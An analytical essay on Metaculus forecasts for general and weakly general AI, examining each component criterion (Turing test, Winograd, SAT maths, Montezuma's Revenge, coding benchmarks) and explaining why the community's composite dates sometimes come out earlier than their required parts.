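Group 11676 counts a score only if it appears in a paper or in a laboratory's official announcements. This rule is sensible but depends on laboratories continuing to use the benchmark. Once most good models score around 90% on a test, it no longer distinguishes them, and companies have little reason to report their scores. Ånestrand noted in February 2025 that most of the best models had no result on either MMLU or APPS.

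The APPS group closed to new forecasts on 29 September 2025 and was due to resolve at the end of December, but Metaculus still listed it as waiting for a resolution in June 2026. A similar group on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was due on 29 August 2025 and was still unresolved in October. A missing score is a plausible cause of the delay, at least for APPS, though the administrators may just have been slow.

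A component question of this kind therefore has two delays in it. If A is the date when some system first has the ability and L is the time until someone publishes the evidence, then the event's date is

Tᵢ = A + L

and L can be long even when A is in the past. Suppose there is a 95% chance that some model will be able to solve 80% of competition problems by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance, in that case, that somebody will have published the score by then. A good forecast for question 7398 would be 57%, although the ability is nearly certain.

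This can make the forecast for general AI higher than the forecast for its required parts, because a developers' statement or a committee vote can settle the general AI question without a published score on either benchmark. In the example, a forecaster could give general AI a 60% chance by the end of 2027 without contradicting the 57%.

The composite question resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities are first publicly described, even if the committee decides later that they meet the criteria. If a company announces a system in 2029 and the committee approves it in 2031, the question resolves to 2029. Slow checking or late evidence can therefore keep the question open for years without making its date later.

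Few of the people forecasting question 7398 seem to have allowed for the possibility that nobody will produce the scores needed to resolve it. In both February and July 2025, the community gave only a 0.4% chance that the event would happen after June 2081 or never. That could be right, since the APPS problems are public and a single researcher could run 1,000 of them through a new model at any time, at little cost. But the interview and competition scores have little value to anyone outside Metaculus, and the 141 forecasters on the question have no obligation to produce them.

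## The weakly general AI question and its parts

Metaculus question 3479 asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Like the general AI question, it requires one system to meet four criteria, but the tests are much easier and don't require a robot. Metaculus also asked separately whether an AI would pass the required Turing test by 2026, which allows a check against a fixed deadline.

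Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives the full criteria as they stood in March 2023. First, the system must reliably pass a Turing test at the level needed for a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. The medal was for a program that could fool enough of the judges in a text chat.

It must also score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Winogrande, a larger collection of such problems, also qualifies, as does any comparable set on which people score at least 90%.

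The third task is the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, in a version from about 2015 to 2020. The system has to match the 75th percentile of that year's students, which in 2016 meant a score of 600 out of 800. It must work from images of the pages. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams but can contain any number of other mathematics problems.

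Finally, the system must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls. It has to explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The question describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. This overstates how easy the SAT task is, since three quarters of the students who take the test score below the required 75th percentile. The rules for resolving and dating the question are the same as for the general AI question.

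### The forecast since 2020

The question opened on 18 January 2020 and was meant to narrow the very wide ranges in published surveys of AI researchers. One survey's interquartile range ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The median forecast among about 20 early forecasters was 2050.

| Reading | Median date | Quartiles | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | about 30 | The Decoder |
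| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | – | about 20 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | – | 2.8 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 10 September 2025, 5 October 2029 | 2.0 | Anthony |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025, 9 May 2030 | 1.8 | Anthony |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026, 5 June 2030 | 1.7 | Anthony |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 2.0 | Anthony |
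| 31 March 2026 | 27 February 2028 | – | 1.9 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026, 1 November 2029 | 1.2 | Metaculus |

Two other readings of the Metaculus median are undated but probably come from 2023 or 2024. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market, cites 18 October 2025, and *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* cites 14 April 2026.

Between December 2024 and March 2026, the median date moved more than 14 months later, so the median wait stayed close to two years. A coherent forecaster can keep moving a date later without repeating a mistake. If the chance of success is the same every month, the median remaining wait stays the same until success occurs. With a two-year median, the chance of success is about 29% a year, the lower quartile is ten months away and the upper quartile is four years away. The quartiles in December 2024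 were fairly close to these, at about nine months and four years ten months away.

The assumption that the chance stayed constant is harder to defend, because models improved a lot over those 15 months. It makes more sense if forecasters thought the main obstacle was something other than the models' ability, such as nobody choosing to run the tests.

The lower-quartile dates from the December 2024, July 2025 and August 2025 forecasts had all passed by mid-January 2026, and the question was still open that summer. These three misses are little more evidence than a single miss, since the forecasts concerned the same event and largely the same months. An administrator could still rule that some earlier system had qualified.

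### What the silver medal required

The Loebner Prize is an awkward standard because its format changed over the years. The 2008 contest, which TechNewsWorld covered, had five-minute conversations. In the 2018 final, four judges questioned four programs and four people over four rounds. In each round, each judge questioned one program and one person by instant message for 25 minutes. Each program therefore faced 100 minutes of questioning, 25 from each judge.

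In Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, a judge describes the same four rounds, with the two conversations side by side on one screen and no rules about topics. The judge says a program had to convince three of the four judges to win the silver medal and $25,000. TechNewsWorld reported that convincing half of the judges was enough for silver, and the BBC reported in 2015 that fooling half would win a grand prize of $100,000 and end the competition for good.

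If a program imitates people perfectly, each of the four judges can only guess, so the program fools at least two of them in 69% of contests but at least three in only 31%. "Reliably pass" can't mean winning nearly every time, because even a perfect imitator would fail that standard.

The contest's entrants were nowhere near it. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) gives the answers of 11 programs to a fixed list of questions, which the organisers used to choose the finalists. When asked whether it consented to being recorded, a program called Aidan replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero. The chatbot Mitsuku won that year. *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (Swansea University, 2019) reports its fourth consecutive win, at a public event with a very different format and no panel of judges, which was the last time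 the organisers held the contest.

Metaculus administrators have since explained how they interpret the silver standard. Because judges in past transcripts gave the chatbots Winograd problems, the administrators expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, not judges with little or no knowledge of the field.

Whether recent models have passed depends largely on this reading. In Jones and Bergen's tests, laypeople picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five minutes, and GPT-5 59% of the time after 15. If four independent judges were equally easy to fool, GPT-4.5 would convince at least two of them in 94% of contests and GPT-5 in 81%. If the medal required three judges, the chances would be 70% and 46%. A strong model would thus have a good chance of silver with lay judges, at least if convincing half of them were enough, but laypeople's verdicts don't meet the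 administrators' standard.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), question 8025, opened on 24 September 2021, two years after the last contest. Administrators resolved it as ambiguous 33 days later, most likely because the prize no longer existed. Its five forecasters had given a median of July 2031, about 11 years before the composite question's median the following spring. They correctly placed the medal before the composite, but five forecasts are very weak evidence. They also put a 10% chance on the defunct contest awarding its first silver medal before 20 October 2021, within weeks of the question opening.

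### The forecast for 2026

Metaculus' question 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, is the most useful component question. It had closed to new forecasts by December 2024, with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. If "by 2026" means before 1 January 2026, the chance of weakly general AI by that date should have been no higher than 60%.

The composite's chances in the table are estimates based on its medians and quartiles, with probability spread evenly between them. The last column gives the chance of weakly general AI by the deadline if an AI passes the silver test by then, assuming that weakly general AI requires a pass.

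| Composite reading | Chance by 1 January 2026 | Chance given a silver pass |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | about 50% | 83% |
| December 2024 | about 31% | 52% |
| July and August 2025 | about 25% | 42% |

None of these readings shows a strict violation. The undated reading, with a median of 18 October 2025, would put the composite a little above 50%, still below 60%. This isn't a proper same-day comparison, because the community prediction of 60% was fixed when its question closed. There would have been a violation in spring 2023 if question 73 had been below 50% then.

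The nesting isn't perfect either, because developers can vouch for a system's ability without holding the test that question 73 asks about.

The spring 2023 forecasts are coherent, but they imply a bold prediction. If an AI passed the silver Turing test by 2026, there would be a five-in-six chance that one system had also met the SAT, Winograd and Atari criteria. That is reasonable only for someone who expects the Turing test to be the last criterion met.

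The middle half of the forecasts on question 73 ran from 40% to 75%, so about a quarter of the forecasters gave the silver test a 40% chance or less. Weakly general AI requires passing that test, so those forecasters would have had to put weakly general AI at 40% or less too, below the community's composite forecast of about 50%.

In Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), 41 forecasters expected AGI to follow the silver test by 1.3 years, with an upper quartile of 2.5 years. That looks impossible to reconcile with the forecasts of October 2025, which put weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI more than five years later, in June 2033.

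The forecasts can be consistent if AGI in the gap question means the same as general AI. The weakly general forecast implies at least a 50% chance of a silver pass by October 2027, and the gap forecast gives a 75% chance that AGI follows within two and a half years. By the And rule, the chance that both happen is at least 50% + 75% − 100% = 25%, so the chance of general AI by about the end of April 2030 must be at least 25%. The general AI forecast gave roughly 33%, which is above that minimum. If the length of the gap were independent of the date of the pass, the minimum would be 37.5%, so the forecasts are consistent only if long gaps are more common in the futures where an AI passes the silver test early.

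In December 2024, question 73 was closed and awaiting resolution, with a year left before its deadline. The case for resolving it Yes is GPT-4.5's result, which Jones and Bergen first circulated in 2025, before the deadline. But the conversations in that test were a fifth as long as the Loebner ones, and the judges weren't the informed judges the administrators describe. The test wouldn't qualify under the administrators' reading of the silver standard, so resolving Yes would require another result from before the deadline.

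A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gave a reason to distrust figures like the 60% anyway, citing the community's Brier scores. These measure the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. On 13 AI questions, community predictions made a year before resolution had an average score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The sample is small, but it gives no evidence that the community could predict AI milestones a year ahead.

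### The case that the early dates were too early

In May 2023 the community gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by July 2024. One critic argued that this was far too high because of the Turing test, the only one of the four criteria in which a judge actively tries to expose the program. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. In the critic's experience, an unpractised judge usually needed only two minutes to tell a chatbot from a person, and the Loebner final gave expert judges much longer. The program also had to hide abilities that would reveal it as a machine. Steve Worswick, who created the chatbot Mitsuku, had pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say they had no idea.

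One commenter asked the critic to imagine a different route, in which AI took over all AI research and development by July 2024. The commenter argued that this would matter far more than a chatbot medal, and that systems capable of winning the medal would soon follow.

The critic accepted that automated research could eventually lead to a silver medal, but thought July 2024 was too soon for that too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said the company wouldn't start training GPT-5 for at least six months. Allowing four months for training and six for testing, the critic put GPT-5's earliest release at September 2024. Fully automating research might also be harder than winning silver, because a program can win by passing for an ordinary person, without being a brilliant researcher.

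By the end of July 2024 there was no qualifying system or fully automated AI research, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. This favours the critic only slightly, because an event with a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four. The critic's claim about two-minute conversations was soon out of date, since GPT-4.5 could fool most laypeople for five minutes. The critic had also guessed that prompting or fine-tuning could stop a model from seeming too clever, and a written persona did help GPT-4.5 a great deal. The critic's central claim, that informed judges with 25 minutes are much harder to fool, is still plausible but untested.

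### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground maze. It is notoriously hard for programs that learn by trial and error. To score any points in the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, get past a rolling skull and reach a key. Random button presses almost never produce that sequence, so the program gets hardly any feedback to learn from.

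The 100-hour limit rules out learning by brute force. At 60 frames a second, it allows 21.6 million frames, or 5.4 million decisions for a program that chooses a new action every four frames. The limit applies to game time, so a slow model can pause the game while it chooses an action. At one decision a second, it would take about two months to use all 100 hours.

The criterion links to an older question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017). It took forecasts from July 2017 to August 2018, and its 90 forecasters settled on June 2019. It closed 17 months before the composite opened, so the two forecasts can't be compared on the same day. Their order was consistent, since a required part should arrive no later than the whole, and June 2019 is about three decades before the composite's early median of 2050. In autumn 2025, more than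 six years after the forecast date, the page still showed no resolution.

The later Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* allows a better comparison. It sets a limit of 30 minutes, compared with 100 hours in the composite question.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game in 30 minutes, December 2024 | 4 August 2024 | 27 July 2025 | 11 October 2026 | 58 |
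| Weakly general AI, December 2024 | 10 September 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 5 October 2029 | 1,554 |
| Game in 30 minutes, November 2025 | 26 April 2025 | 29 April 2026 | 14 June 2027 | 62 |
| Weakly general AI, 30 October 2025 | – | 17 October 2027 | – | about 1,700 |

The forecast for the composite question is later than the forecast for the game question at every point with figures for both. A system that needed 50 hours to learn the game could meet the composite's game criterion but not the game question's. The game question's shorter limit should make it harder than the composite's game criterion, unless "learn to play" means much less than exploring 24 rooms. If it is harder, its forecasters must have expected a system to meet the composite's game criterion even sooner than the date they gave for the game question.

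These forecasts were probably too optimistic. Both lower quartiles were already in the past when the forecasts were recorded, which suggests that many users hadn't updated their answers. A related forecast was also far too high. In early 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked what the best score in Montezuma's Revenge would be by February 2023 for a program with no prior knowledge of the game. The median forecast was 1.08 million points, and the result was 43,791. Even the lower quartile was three times the result. The question's scale began at about 43,800, presumably the record at the time, so it seems nobody had improved on it in two years.

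By 2026, the lack of new records on Montezuma's Revenge seems more likely to be due to researchers losing interest than to the game being too hard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, on a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that a model has to learn by playing. Montezuma's Revenge also requires well-timed jumps, which those turn-based games don't, but a model that can learn new games by reasoning doesn't have to rely on random button presses to find the first key.

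### Is the Atari game all that remains?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, posted that systems had met three of the four criteria. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post testing an OpenAI agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, also says the question remained open because of the game, and calls it resolved "in spirit since 2020".

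Mollick returned to the subject in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick said that Metaculus forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The median was October 2042 in spring 2022, so this is true only if most of the median's fall to January 2026 came before ChatGPT's release.

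Mollick's list names three different models, but the composite question requires a single model to meet every criterion. By 2026 that was a small problem, because newer models were better than all three at nearly everything. The individual claims are more doubtful. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test that used lay judges and five-minute conversations. GPT-3 came close to 90% on the original Winograd problems but scored well below that on Winogrande, though there is little reason to think current models would miss the 90% threshold.

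The SAT criterion is the strangest of the four because, taken literally, its limit on SAT exams in the training data could disqualify every leading model for a reason unrelated to ability. A model that can solve research problems in mathematics can certainly reach the 75th percentile on a school exam. But leading models learn from huge collections of web text, which very probably include more than ten SAT exams, and companies rarely publish what they used.

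A company could comply by filtering SAT exams out of the data before training a new model, which wouldn't be hard because the criterion allows all other mathematics problems. But it would have to care enough about a Metaculus question to filter them out and say publicly that it had. Administrators could also ignore the limit. Some quotations of the criterion leave the limit out, so Metaculus may have dropped it, as it dropped the 75% minimum from the general AI question's exam criterion.

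If the game were the only requirement left, the composite forecast should have been close to the forecast for the game. In autumn 2025 the composite's median was nearly 18 months later than the median for learning the game in 30 minutes. Forecasters on the composite question may have been less hopeful about the game, but they also had good reason to worry about the silver standard, the SAT limit and the requirement for one unified system. One trader on Manifold's end-of-2025 market bet against weak AGI because of the game and the unified-system requirement together.

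A laboratory could meet that last requirement with little effort by taking one language model and training it further on Winograd problems, SAT-style mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge. The same weights would handle all three, and the model could explain its answers and name the objects on the screen, as the question's definition of a unified system requires. Administrators might still object that the system was built for the tests. Training on narrow tasks can also make a model worse at others, so the first system to qualify as "weakly general" could be less general than the model it came from.

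## Why a composite date can come out too early

In mid-2026 Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and general AI in November 2030. On a third question, 357 of them gave a median forecast of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI, which makes little sense.

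*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* discusses a long-standing mismatch. When asked about an earlier version of it, commenters guessed that too few motivated people were looking for such contradictions, that different people had answered each question, and that users forget to update their forecasts. On another forum, when the general AI date was 2038, someone remarked that people had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice and it still hadn't gone away.

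This mismatch may be harmless, because the gap between two medians can differ from the median gap. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Weak AGI arrives after 1, 2 or 8 years, and general AI after 2, 9 or 10 years respectively. The medians are 2 and 9 years, which are seven years apart, but the waits between the two events are 1, 7 and 2 years, with a median of 2. A composite date that is earlier than the date for a required part needs another explanation, because the composite's median can't be earlier than the part's when the same people answer both questions coherently and with the same weights.

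### Answering the title

A user can read "When will the first general AI system be devised", think of AGI, and enter a date without looking at the criteria. If many users do this, the general AI date should shift after general news about AI but hardly at all after news about robots or Turing tests. The date would be too early if most people's idea of AGI leaves out building a model car. It could also be too late, because someone who thinks AGI must be able to do every job might give a date well after a system has passed all four tests.

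In a forum discussion of the weakly general AI question, one commenter warned that its criteria differ a lot from the usual meaning of AGI, and that it was unclear what share of forecasters had read "this fine print". Another replied, also without data, that most Metaculus users are probably used to checking how a question's definition departs from its intent.

The "key factors" that users attach to a question offer some evidence. In December 2026, Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* had twelve, including a war over Taiwan, regulation, funding and delays to power-grid permits. None mentioned a Turing test, a robot or either benchmark. On the question about robots building a personal computer, all four displayed factors were about robots or the assembly task. In Longterm Wiki's February copy of the general AI page, the Taiwan war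 had 83 votes, more than any other factor shown. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a war that cut off the supply of chips would affect all four criteria, and the people who write and vote on factors may not be typical forecasters.

Readers also often see the date without its definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It mentions that the definition has four conditions but leaves the details to Metaculus's site. Someone who makes a forecast after reading only a summary like that has little reason to consider the condition about assembling a model car.

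Few forecasters seem to have noticed that errors in the exam's answer key had put the old virology threshold almost out of reach. This also suggests that they weren't reading closely, although a careful reader could have missed the problem too, because finding it required knowing about the answer key.

### Different forecasters

The questions have very different numbers of forecasters.

| Question | Forecasters | Reading | Compared with general AI |
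|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | about 1,900 | December 2026 | – |
| Adversarial Turing test | 175 | October 2025 | 9% |
| 80% of competition coding problems | 139 | February 2025 | 7% |
| Exam benchmark | 90 | August 2025 | 5% |
| Robots building a personal computer | 19 | June 2026 | 1% |

Even if everyone who answered the Turing test question also answered the general AI question, about 1,700 people forecast general AI without forecasting the test, so the groups differ. The general AI date comes out too early only if the people who forecast it are more optimistic than the people who forecast the components, which the counts don't prove.

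The AGI question may attract forecasters who give dates that are too early, because someone excited by a new model is more likely to look up that famous question than an obscure one about PC assembly. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* worried that the average forecaster gets worse as more people join in. But robot enthusiasts could just as easily gather on the robot questions and give dates that are too early there, which would hide an inversion (an AGI date earlier than the date for one of its required parts).

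People who forecast both questions may also have more influence on one than the other, because Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. Suppose all 175 Turing test forecasters are among the 1,900 on the general AI question. They would have about 88% of the weight there if their forecasts were the newest, and practically none if those forecasts were the oldest.

### Forecasts that nobody updates

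If users revise the general AI forecast after big news but leave the component forecasts alone, good news about AI would move the general AI date towards the component dates or past them, and bad news would move it away from them.

All three forecasts can be compared from February 2025 until autumn 2025, when the Turing test and coding forecasts have their last dated readings. The last column of the table uses the recency formula to estimate how much weight the new forecasters would have had by autumn if nobody else had updated.

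| Question | February 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Median moved | New forecasters | Their weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | April 2030 | June 2033 | 38 months later | about 300 | 98% |
| Turing test | February 2029 | May 2029 | 3 months later | 4 | 15% |
| Coding | February 2027 | May 2027 | 3 months later | 2 | 9% |

New forecasters alone could have replaced almost the whole general AI forecast in eight months, while the Turing test forecast stayed mostly the same unless earlier forecasters returned to it. The Metaculus median for the coding question was 5 April 2027 in July, with one more forecaster than in February, so even that small shift was gradual.

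In 2026 Metaculus's general AI date moved earlier instead. It was still February 2033 in June. The November 2030 reading came soon afterwards, and by December the date was 15 April 2030, 34 months earlier than in June. The median for weakly general AI, another busy question, also moved earlier between the first two readings, from June 2028 to September 2027. On both questions, the wait from the day of each reading shrank by at least a third.

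Similar swings have happened before. According to one forum user, the general AI median was June 2036 in July 2022 and July 2043 two months later.

Neglect best explains the changing gap between the general AI and Turing test dates. The gap was 14 months in February 2025 and 49 months in October. If the test median hasn't moved since, the gap was 11 months in December 2026. A constant tendency to put the composite too early wouldn't produce such swings. Forecasters could have had good reasons for them, for instance if they became more pessimistic about robots but not about Turing tests in 2025. But they would then have had to shift their robot forecasts by more than three years and back again within about a year.

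A neglected component forecast can also give a date that is too early, because some of its probability is still on dates that have passed. If the composite and component dates are both too early, they can still be in the right order.

Metaculus tried to deal with this in June 2025, when it announced that it would automatically withdraw old forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. That limit works for a question that lasts a year, but the Turing test question runs from July 2022 to January 2100. Its oldest forecasts can stand for nearly eight years, until mid-April 2030, which is also when the community expects general AI. On the coding question, the first withdrawals are due in June 2027, a few weeks after the question's median date as of autumn 2025.

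Users can also reaffirm an old forecast with one click. Metaculus's *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduces the button by noting that some forecasts "grow stale". A reaffirmed forecast gets the same weight as a new one, even if the user hasn't reconsidered it.

### Overrating combinations

People sometimes judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable,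 because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

The students saw both options together, whereas Metaculus users see the composite and its components on separate pages. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment closer to the Metaculus case, with professional forecasters and planners at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe.

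The four AGI criteria less obviously form a coherent story. Passing an exam doesn't explain why a robot would build a car, though a single cause, such as a breakthrough in training, could make success on all four seem plausible. Metaculus users also have more practice with probabilities than most students, but the conference participants were professional forecasters and still made the mistake.

A milder version of the error seems more likely. In the 1970s the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people chose the second bet, even though it wins only 48% of the time and the first wins 50%. People seem to start from the high chance of each step and not reduce it enough for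 the number of steps.

With dates, the matching mistake is to use the median for whichever of the four criteria should take longest as the median for general AI. Suppose the criteria are independent, and each has a constant yearly chance of being met that gives it a 50% chance within five years. The chance that all four are met within five years is only 6%. For that chance to reach 50%, each criterion has to reach 84%, which takes more than 13 years. A forecaster who answered "five years" would be about eight years too early without breaking the ordering rule. The real criteria share causes, so the error would be smaller, but it could still be several years.

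People who answer only the question's title can't make this mistake, because it requires thinking about the four criteria. The mistake also makes the composite date too early in every year, never too late. The 49-month gap in October 2025 is therefore hard to explain this way, though the 14-month gap in February of that year would fit. None of these experiments asked people for dates, so how strongly the effect applies to dates is a guess.

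### No reward for agreement

Metaculus users can't profit from a contradiction between forecasts by trading, and their scores give them little reason to remove one. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* describes a baseline score, which compares a forecast with an even spread of probability over all outcomes, and a peer score, which compares it with other people's forecasts on the same question. Neither score depends on the user's forecasts on other questions.

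Users get the best expected score by entering what they believe, so someone who notices a contradiction and corrects their own forecast can expect to gain. On these questions the gain is very small, because Metaculus averages the score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. The Turing test question is scheduled to last about 929 months. If a user's new forecast scores 100 points better than the old one, keeping it for a month adds about 0.1 points to the final score.

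One person can't move the published date much either. A new forecast on the general AI question gets just over 1% of the weight, and less as other people forecast after it. In a prediction market, a trader with enough money could close the gap alone, but on Metaculus dozens of people would have to decide it was worth fixing.

This explains why contradictions last. The mismatch between forecasts of the wait after weak AGI is consistent with this, since it lasted for years after people had written about it. But this doesn't explain how contradictions start, or why the composite would be the forecast that is too early.

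Two Metaculus features could help. According to its FAQ, the site can group closely related questions on one page, which makes it easier to spot forecasts that seem to conflict. But it scores each question separately and doesn't force the community predictions to agree. It also has conditional pairs, in which users forecast one event assuming that another does or doesn't happen. A forecast of general AI by 2030, assuming a robot has built the car by then, would be very useful for checking the composite. Conditional pairs only accept yes-or-no questions, though, so somebody would first have to write yes-or-no versions of both questions with a deadline.

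In 2026 Metaculus offered prizes for linking related questions. *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool* (Hickman, 2026) promised a forecasting bot to every Metaculus Cup participant who linked at least one pair. Each bot would forecast using its owner's links, and the prizes depended on how it did against a bot without any. This rewards links that improve forecasts, which is close to rewarding consistency, but the contest was for the Cup, not for questions that may stay open for decades.

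### Can an inconsistent crowd still be useful?

One forum commenter who defended Metaculus conceded that it was "full of glaring inconsistencies", but argued that its users know this and could easily fix most of them. Almost all of these users are unpaid, and the site has thousands of questions, each with long rules and in constant need of updating. Only 601 people had more than 1,000 points at the time, and one user with exactly 1,000 had forecast on six questions. The most active users burn out. Finding a contradiction therefore doesn't show that the critic is a better forecaster, and the commenter suggested winning a tournament as a fairer test.

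Being busy is a good excuse for the forecasters, but it only partly defends the forecast, because it doesn't make a wrong date more useful to a reader who wants to know when AGI will arrive. Another commenter thought the long-range dates were worth little even without contradictions, because nobody had shown that crowds can predict new technology that far ahead. Someone replied that the alternatives are worse, and that a reader who knows little about a subject should still trust Metaculus over a newspaper opinion piece.

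When a single forecaster's predictions contradict each other, it is a sign of inaccuracy. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, compared nine agents and found that the most consistent was also the most accurate. It argues that individually reasonable forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if they all err together, as if describing a different world. This argument applies less well to a crowd, because when different people answer different questions, their combined forecasts can contradict each other even if each person is consistent.

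How much a contradiction matters depends on its cause. If nobody has updated the component forecasts, the general AI date is probably the better guide. If people overestimate the chance of several things all happening, the component dates are better, and the general AI date should be later than all of them. If most users respond to the question's title rather than its detailed criteria, the date may be a fair forecast of AGI in the everyday sense but a poor forecast of when an AI will pass the four tests.

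### Comparing the same people on the same day

Metaculus could separate most of these explanations with the individual forecasts it already stores and one new round of forecasting. It would need component questions that copy the general AI criteria word for word and accept the same evidence, so that a composite date earlier than a component's date would be a real contradiction. If the published dates showed such a contradiction, Metaculus could recalculate both dates using only people who had answered both questions, weighting them equally. It could then ask those people to forecast both again on the same day.

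| Cause of the inversion | Same people, old forecasts | Same people, new forecasts on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Different forecasters | Disappears | Disappears |
| Forecasts that nobody updates | Remains | Disappears |
| Answering the title | Remains | Remains |
| Overrating combinations | Remains | Remains |

If the inversion survived both steps, Metaculus could show the four criteria beside the general AI question to a random half of the group. People who had been answering from the title alone should then give later dates, while people who overestimate how likely several things are to happen together should still do so. Metaculus should ask everyone the general AI question first, because a question about the model Ferrari would remind them that a robot has to build it. To test whether the lack of a reward matters, Metaculus could offer some of the group a prize for forecasts that don't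 contradict each other.

The existing questions have too few active users for this. The Turing test question gained four forecasters in eight months, so waiting for people to update both forecasts on the same day could take years. Metaculus would have to invite people instead. Those who accept will probably be keener and more careful than the average user. If their general AI date differs a lot from the published one, we could infer little about other users' consistency from theirs.
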